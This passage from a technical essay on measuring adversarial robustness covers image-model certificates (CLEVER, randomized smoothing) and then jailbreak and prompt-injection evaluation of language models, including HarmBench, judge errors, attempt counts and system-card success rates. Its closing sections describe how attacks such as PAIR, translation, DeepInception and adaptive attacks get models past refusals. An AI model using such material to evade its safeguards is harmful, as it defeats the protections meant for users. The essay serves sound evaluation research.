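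The threshold attack would need much more memory and computation on larger pictures. For a picture of 227 by 227 pixels, the size that Su and colleagues used for ImageNet, standard CMA-ES would have to store a matrix of about 24 billion numbers. The few-pixel attack scales better, because it needs only five numbers for each pixel it changes. The one-pixel attack succeeded on 16% of 150 ImageNet pictures with the same number of evaluations as on CIFAR-10.

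Kotyan and Vargas designed the protocol so that testers could compare neural networks with logic-based and evolutionary hybrids, but all ten models they tested are neural networks. It is therefore still unknown whether evolutionary search works equally well on a hybrid whose confidence changes only in jumps.

Kotyan and Vargas acknowledge that the protocol leaves out rotations and shifts, and they propose adding these and colour changes later. Rotations and shifts would need the least computation of any part of the assessment. An attacker who may turn a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction chooses only three numbers. Trying every whole degree with every whole-pixel shift takes 2,989 queries, so a tester could check the entire grid without an evolutionary search.

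## Scores and certificates that do not rely on a chosen attack

Every test discussed so far searches for adversarial examples and treats a failed search as evidence of robustness. Some researchers have tried to assess robustness without this search by estimating how far away the nearest adversarial example must be, proving that none exists within a certain distance, or measuring how far a perturbation shifts a network's internal representation of an image. Each approach removes some of the dependences described above and keeps others.

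### Estimating a safe distance from slopes

Suppose a network's logit for "cat" is 2 higher than its logit for "dog", and near this picture the difference changes by at most 8 per unit of distance. The lead can't disappear within a distance of 2/8 = 0.25, so no smaller perturbation can turn "cat" into "dog". Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a score called CLEVER on this argument. For an image x with the winning class c, no perturbation changes the answer if its size is at most

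$$\beta=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j},$$

where f_j is the logit of class j and L_j is the steepest slope of f_c − f_j within a chosen radius of x. As in the distance formula for linear classifiers, the slope is the gradient's L2 norm for L2 perturbations and its L1 norm for L∞ perturbations.

The formula gives a true lower bound if L_j is correct, but nobody can check the slope at every point around an image. CLEVER therefore computes the gradient at 1,024 random points, keeps the largest norm, and repeats this 500 times. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these batch maxima can follow only three families of distributions. CLEVER fits the one with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull distribution, and uses the fitted upper end as L_j. This takes 512,000 gradients per image for each wrong class, compared with roughly 1,900 gradient steps for the whole of AutoAttack.

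Computing the score doesn't require an attack, but an attack that succeeds with a perturbation smaller than the score shows that the score isn't a lower bound. On 100 ImageNet images, the L2 score was too high for at most 4% of images on two networks, but for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. On one small CIFAR-10 network, with the second most likely class as the target, the L2 score averaged 0.60, but the C&W attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.26.

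### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that gradient masking distorts CLEVER scores just as it distorts the results of attacks. His example puts a staircase function, which rounds each input value to one of 255 levels, in front of an ordinary network. The result is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network the same score as a constant function.

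The one-dimensional models A and B from earlier show the effect. At x = 0.48, B's two logits differ by 0.4 and the slope of the difference is 20, so the score is 0.02, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. A makes the same predictions as B, but its output is a step function, so its sampled slopes are all zero and its score is as high as the sampling radius allows.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows, and made the ramps so narrow that random samples are unlikely to land on one. For a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples of 3,072 values give about 1.6 billion chances to hit a ramp, so the ramps would have to take up less than a billionth of each step to be missed. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic has a similar effect. Neurons can also saturate until their gradients round to zero,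 and CLEVER does not detect this.

The designers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). CLEVER uses logits, so saturation in the final conversion to confidences doesn't affect it, and its random samples are likely to escape small regions where the gradient is masked. For rounding and similar steps, they followed Athalye and colleagues in ignoring the step when computing the gradient. This requires knowing how the model processes its input, and they say CLEVER is meant only for white-box use.

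The remedy was tested on an ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing. One keeps only three of the eight bits in each colour value, and the other applies JPEG compression. The table shows average L2 scores for three choices of target class.

| Preprocessing | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Three-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
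| JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The preprocessing didn't inflate the scores, so the remedy works when the tester knows which step to ignore. Goodfellow had already allowed for this, but objected that a tester who doesn't know about the masking gets a high score and no warning. The reply doesn't solve that problem. The front end that Boytsov and colleagues put before a classifier contained no rounding, so a tester looking for a non-differentiable step wouldn't have found one. Using logits also doesn't help when neurons saturate deeper in the network.

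The remedy also invalidates the proof behind the score. Three-bit colour rounds values down to multiples of 32, so raising a colour value from 31 to 32 changes the network's input from 0 to 32. The slope of the network without the rounding does not reflect that jump. The corrected score may still be a useful indicator, but it no longer estimates a proven bound for the model with its preprocessing.

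CLEVER does not search for an adversarial example, and it does not need a perturbation budget because its result is a distance. That result still depends on the norm and on whether the model's gradients show how its output changes.

### A certificate from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid gradients altogether. They take any classifier f, add random noise to many copies of a picture, and let f label each copy. The smoothed classifier g gives the most common label:

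$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise η is normally distributed and independent for each colour value, with standard deviation σ. If f gives the most common label with probability p_A and no other label with probability above p_B, then g keeps its answer under every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

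Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and the rest "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

In the proof, the classifier that a perturbation would damage most, among all those that label 90% of the copies "cat", has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. That boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, which is a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where exactly half the copies are still labelled "cat". Every other classifier that starts with the same 90% still labels at least half of them "cat" after the move. Only the length of the perturbation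 matters, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nothing beyond the L2 radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone.

Models A and B get identical certificates because they assign the same labels. With σ = 0.1, noise leaves 57.9% of the copies of x = 0.48 on the dark side, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, which is the true distance. The method needs no gradients or confidences, so it would also work on a spiking network or a set of hand-written rules.

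For a real network, the tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds for an ImageNet image and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The number of samples also limits the radius the tester can certify, to about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

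The table shows their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5. At that noise level, 100,000 copies can't certify more than about 1.9, so the entry probably belongs to σ = 1.)

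The best noise level depends on the radius. Strong noise can certify larger radii than weak noise, but on fewer images, because it leaves fewer of them recognisable. The curves of two smoothed classifiers can therefore cross, as robustness curves do, so the tester's choice of radius can still decide which classifier ranks higher.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

A certificate for g doesn't guarantee that f is robust. f may have adversarial examples very close to the picture, in regions so small that random noise rarely lands in them. These examples barely affect the vote, but an attacker who can query f directly can still use them.

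Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy g, which means labelling many noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can make it decline more often, even within the certified radius, by altering an image so that the vote is almost tied.

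Certificates also favour classifiers trained on noisy images. A network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy copies, and its smoothed version will then have a low certified accuracy, however robust the original network is. These certificates therefore do not rank ordinary networks fairly.

### Why L∞ is harder

For a picture with d colour values, an L2 certificate of radius R is also an L∞ certificate of radius R/√d, by the conversion used earlier for budgets. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55, so the example's radius of 0.64 becomes 0.0116, or about 2.9 steps of 1/255. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so the same radius becomes 0.4 of a step, which is less than the smallest change an image file can store.

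Two papers from 2020 show that a different kind of noise can't avoid this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across the colour values. With standard deviation σ, the largest L∞ radius that anyone can certify from the two probabilities is at most

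$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

With the example's numbers, this is 5.1 steps for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for ImageNet. A better choice of noise could improve on the normal distribution's 2.9 steps, but it couldn't reach the usual budget of 8.

The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values, much like classifier Q, which told day from night by the mean. Random noise mostly cancels out when added up, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only as √d. An L∞ attacker pushes every value the same way, which shifts the sum in proportion to d, so in high dimensions the noise is too small to hide the attack.

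In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the noise is independent across values. They prove that if the noise gives an L∞ guarantee for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the colour values. They conclude that the noise will eventually hide the picture.

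That last step is less certain than the proof. Cohen and colleagues point out that people can still recognise a high-resolution picture under noise that would ruin a small one. Blum and colleagues found results consistent with this when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ in the same proportion. The certified L∞ accuracy stayed about the same, so the extra noise that the theorem requires did little harm. But enlarging a picture adds no detail, and that much noise may be too much for a task that depends on fine detail.

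Certifying an ImageNet classifier against the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 requires very strong noise. The certified L2 radius must be 6.1, so with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, σ would have to be at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues' classifier had only 44% ordinary accuracy at σ = 1.

These theorems cover only certificates that treat the base classifier as unknown. Smoothing treats it this way, which lets it work on any model but limits it under L∞. A method that examines the network's weights can use more information, but Cohen and colleagues found that none had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

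### Certified and measured accuracy

Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 2/255, the best result among the seven methods they compared in 2020. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports lower figures at larger radii for a randomised defence called HyCAS: 44.3% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% for ImageNet at 1.5. Both figures beat every earlier method in the paper's comparison, but methods outside it may have scored higher.

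Most empirical figures are for other budgets. Among the models in *VanillaBench* (2026), accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and from 26% to 64% on ImageNet at 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 in 2024.

Converting the certificates from L2 to L∞ gives a minimum for the gap between empirical and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.75 guarantees an L∞ radius of about 3.4 steps. A model with 74% empirical accuracy at 8 steps should have at least that accuracy at 3.4 steps, so the gap between it and HyCAS's certified 44.3% is at least 29 points. On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 1.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of about one step for images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the gap is at least 30 points. A certificate designed for L∞ might narrow either gap.

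These figures come from different models, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a difference in robustness. The certified models may be less robust, their certificates may be loose, or AutoAttack may be missing adversarial examples on the others. Attacking HyCAS at the radius of its certificates would help, because its true robust accuracy at that radius lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

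The HyCAS paper reports 8.52% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. That radius is eight times σ, but Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify at most 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies. Either the paper uses a different calculation or the figure is wrong, and a comparison with ordinary smoothing should show which.

Smoothing removes the dependence on the attack and on gradients. The certified accuracy still depends on the norm and the radius, and now also on how well the base classifier handles noise. Certificates can also rank models in the wrong order, for example if one model has a certified accuracy of 44% and a true robust accuracy of 50%, and another has 40% and 70%.

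### Shifts inside the network

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measure what a perturbation does inside a network instead of whether it changes the answer. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had no defence. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three attacks at one of five budgets, with three networks for each combination.

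For each network, they recorded the 64 values in the last hidden layer for 1,000 test digits, before and after an attack. They reduced these values to three dimensions and measured how far the attack moved each digit, relative to the typical distance between two unperturbed digits. They describe such measurements as "architecture- and attack-agnostic".

Their main finding is that the same defences can rank differently by accuracy than by these shifts. When each network was tested with the attack it was trained on, the "L∞" networks lost the least accuracy. Averaged over all three attacks, the same networks shifted the most at the three largest budgets. They therefore go from best to worst, while the other two kinds keep their order relative to each other.

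The three attacks each take one step along the gradient but scale it differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget, as PGD's formula does. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues call "L∞" divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the value with the steepest slope moves by the full budget. For a gradient of (4, 1, −0.1) and a budget of 8, FGSM changes the values by (8, 8, −8) and the "L∞" attack by (8, 2, −0.2).

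FGSM and the "L∞" attack both stay within the same L∞ limit, but the "L∞" attack uses much less of what the limit allows. At 8/255, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for FGSM. The undefended networks lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy under the "L∞" attack and 23.2 under FGSM. That difference shows that the "L∞" attack is weaker, not that the norm matters. Apart from clipping at black and white, the "L∞" perturbation points in the same direction as the L2 one and is only shorter.

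The "L∞" networks therefore had the best accuracy because they faced the easiest test. The table shows the results at the largest budget when all the networks are attacked with FGSM. The shifts are in thousandths of a unit, and two unperturbed digits are typically about 30 apart.

| Training | Accuracy loss, own attack | Accuracy loss, FGSM | Shift, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6 points | 12.5 |
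| FGSM | 32.6 points | 32.6 points | 6.1 |
| L2 | 39.8 points | 41.2 points | 7.5 |
| "L∞" | 17.3 points | 72.1 points | 9.5 |

Accuracy and shift rank the networks in the same order under FGSM. At the three largest budgets, the "L∞" networks also lost more accuracy than the other defended networks under all three attacks. The two measures disagreed because accuracy was measured under a different attack for each network, while the shifts were measured under the same attacks for all of them. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the choice of attack explains the ranking, and suggest matching future budgets by the size of the perturbation actually applied. They present the shift as the way to compare networks fairly, but accuracy is also comparable when every network is tested with the same attack.

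The shift also depends on the attack, because it is measured on images perturbed by white-box attacks at a chosen budget. If a model's gradient is exactly zero, all three attacks leave the image unchanged, so the measured shift is zero and the model would look perfectly stable. The tester also needs access to a hidden layer, but a decision tree doesn't have one and the owner of a commercial model may not give access.

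The result also depends on how the hidden layer is described. Another of the paper's measures is the share of attacked digits that still have their original version among their ten nearest unperturbed neighbours. For the undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, this share was 87% when Ismalej and colleagues used all 64 values, but only 25% after the reduction to three dimensions.

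## The same biases in tests of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model handles during a task, such as an email or a web page, and it succeeds if the model follows the instruction. The usual score for both is the attack success rate.

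These tests differ from image tests in two ways. No agreed norm limits the change, because an attacker may rewrite a request completely as long as it still asks for the same thing. And a harmful answer isn't a wrong label that a program can look up. A judge has to read the answer and decide, and the judge is often another language model. For n requests with up to K answers each, a common definition is

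$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some } t\le K\big],$$

where y_it is the model's answer to request q_i on attempt t, and J is 1 if the judge calls that answer a success. The score therefore depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as on the model and the attack.

| In image tests | In language-model tests |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | A judge calls the answer harmful |
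| Perturbation budget and number of queries | Number of attempts |
| Surrogate model | The earlier models on which someone gathered the attacks |
| Perturbation type | Prompt format, language, number of turns |

### Eighteen attacks on 33 models

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on jailbreaks were using at least nine different test set-ups. Nobody had standardised the length of the model's answer, which alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge only looked for certain phrases. *HarmBench* fixed the length and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, using a list of 510 harmful behaviours.

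Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model against GCG, a gradient-based attack. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time on that model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% on two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. But averaged over all the attacks, both versions of Llama 2 were more robust than the new model. Training against one attack had improved robustness most against that attack, just as training an image model on perturbations limited by one norm improves robustness most under that norm.

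### What the judge counts as a success

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third uses the language model Qwen3-30B, which is instructed to rate whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

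| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone do harm. The classifier scores translation much higher than Qwen3 does and DeepInception much lower, so the judges differ in more than strictness.

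Qwen3's ranking isn't neutral either, because Qwen3 helped write the prompts for PAP, which came first when Qwen3 was the judge. Nguyen and colleagues disclose this overlap and say that nobody has validated the judge for this use.

Some disagreements come from different definitions. HarmBench counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. A judge that counts only specific and convincing answers may reject the same answer. A developer may prefer the first definition for testing whether the model still refuses under attack, and the second for measuring how much the model helps an attacker.

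A test can also include requests that aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study, in which models had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. The ten political requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules, but the researchers judged that complying would clearly do so in one case, might in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. Counting a harmless answer as a failure is a similar mistake to counting an unrecognisable picture as an adversarial example.

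### When the judge is wrong

Even with an agreed definition, a judge makes mistakes. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability α. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected score for one answer per request is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the first model's measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% for the second model, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks 14 percentage points less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its answers.

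In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes to features such as the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model could therefore seem more robust just because of how it writes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors by having people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from four open models, in response to plain requests and four attacks. People agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper apparently swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside that number and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless answers.) Four other judges then classified a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. Their average accuracy was 57% according to one passage of the paper and 53% according to another, when guessing would give 50%.

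The paper concludes that judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests, but its sample makes them look worse than they are over a whole test. The first judge had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. It does show that a flagged answer is weak evidence that the attack succeeded. Having the judges vote wouldn't solve this, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

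In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. It can generate up to 10,000 answers per request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This is reasonable if the test stops at the first flagged answer, but it may understate the success rate of an attack that would have produced a truly harmful answer soon after.

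A language model's measured robustness can be too high or, because of false alarms, too low, so it isn't an upper bound on the true value.

### One attempt or a hundred

If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87.$$

The same model and attack can therefore have a reported success rate of 2% with one attempt per request or 87% with 100. From an average of 2%, 87% is the most that 100 independent attempts can reach, and they reach it only if every request has the same chance of success. An attack that always works on two requests out of 100 and never on the others still has a success rate of 2% after 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed 87%.

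Measured rates usually lie between these extremes. All three rows of the table concern prompt injection. The first comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other two come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | At least one success | If every case had the same chance |
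|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 attempts | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed set of attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 attempts | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% in 200 attempts | 67% |

The coding test had 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, all in 13 of the scenarios. The risk is higher than 0.56% for a user whose work resembles one of those 13, and probably lower for one whose work resembles any of the other 27.

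Counting successful attempts can rank two systems differently from counting broken scenarios. In the computer-use test, which had 14 scenarios, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking and 6.21% without it. But they succeeded at least once in seven scenarios with thinking and nine without.

Many comparisons allow some attacks more attempts than others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, and GCG had one. With 392 independent answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

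They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. As it increased, the average success rate for one answer stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so more were likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

A tester can check how much an attack adds by repeating the original requests the same number of times without it. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests on Llama 2, collecting 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge. Both figures are probably inflated, because many of the requests aren't really harmful.

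Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with their 50 requests. With one answer per request, the success rate on Llama 2 was 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the answers and judged the rate to be roughly 42%. Some of the answers that only the automated judges counted as successes were incoherent text.

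The effect of judge errors also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have a measured attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In tests on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed DeepInception one answer per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both were allowed at most five answers, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack had also been cut from five separate starting points to one, so the change in the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

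### Attacks gathered on earlier models

Many tests use a fixed collection of attacks, which avoids searching for new ones. People build the collection from attacks that worked on earlier models, so those models act as surrogates. A new model may pass because it differs from the surrogates, or because its developer trained it on similar attacks.

The fixed set of attacks in the Opus 5 system card came from a public competition. Gray Swan, a security company, built the set with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. From the competition's 28 scenarios, they kept 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between the target models. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 16.5% with 15 attempts against the best model from another company. Anthropic notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result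 isn't directly comparable, because that model was one of the competitors' targets when they created the attacks. Choosing attacks that transfer well reduces the dependence on any one surrogate, but all of the attacks predate the newest models.

Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed test sets can create false confidence, and it has stopped reporting results on an older set because its models had scored at or near the best possible for several releases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

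The system card therefore adds tests in which the attacker learns from the model's responses. For coding, however, Gray Swan's attacking program learned on a set of earlier models, and the testers then used it on the new ones in the same 40 scenarios, so this is still partly a transfer attack. With extended thinking, the success rate per attempt was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was one of the models the program learned on, some of the improvement comes from the choice of surrogate. A test in which people attack the latest model directly would settle this, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the card was published.

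In other respects these tests are harsher than real use. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, notes that a low attack success rate with one set of prompts or one judge doesn't establish broad robustness, and that a high rate under adaptive attack doesn't necessarily describe the risk from ordinary users.

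### Format, language and number of turns

Testers of image models can set comparable perturbation budgets for two norms. With language models, there is no known way to compare the size of the change made by translating a prompt with that made by reformatting it, so testers can only report results for each kind of perturbation separately.

The setting in which a model is tested makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

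Which of two models appears more robust can also change from one test to another. In the Opus 5 system card, attacks in the computer-use test succeeded on 0.82% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.25% against Claude Sonnet 5. In a web browser, the rates were 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. All four figures are with extended thinking and without added safeguards. The attacks came from a program in the first test and from professional testers in the second, so the reversal may be due to the attacker as much as to the setting.

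Longer conversations can also expose failures that single messages miss. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On election-related requests, the model gave a harmless answer to 99.67% of single harmful messages and responded appropriately in 90% of longer conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99.30% and 60%, though the 60% rose to 94% in Anthropic's own app, which adds standing instructions to every conversation. The gaps don't come only from the number of turns, because the two tests measure different things and a harmless answer isn't always an appropriate one.

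### Small test sets

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly. With 50 requests, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. This margin is too small to explain the 93-point gap between two judges in the translation test, but large enough to explain many of the differences between attacks.

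More attempts don't fix this if there are still few scenarios. In the coding test, when safeguards were added to Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to eleven out of 40. The increase is probably due to a few rare successes happening to fall in different scenarios, rather than to the safeguards creating three new weaknesses.

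The September system card gives margins of error with its results, which makes such cases easier to recognise. On the longer conversations about self-harm without the app's standing instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 60%, plus or minus 14 points, and Opus 5 scored 69%, plus or minus 9 points. Those results don't show which model responds better.
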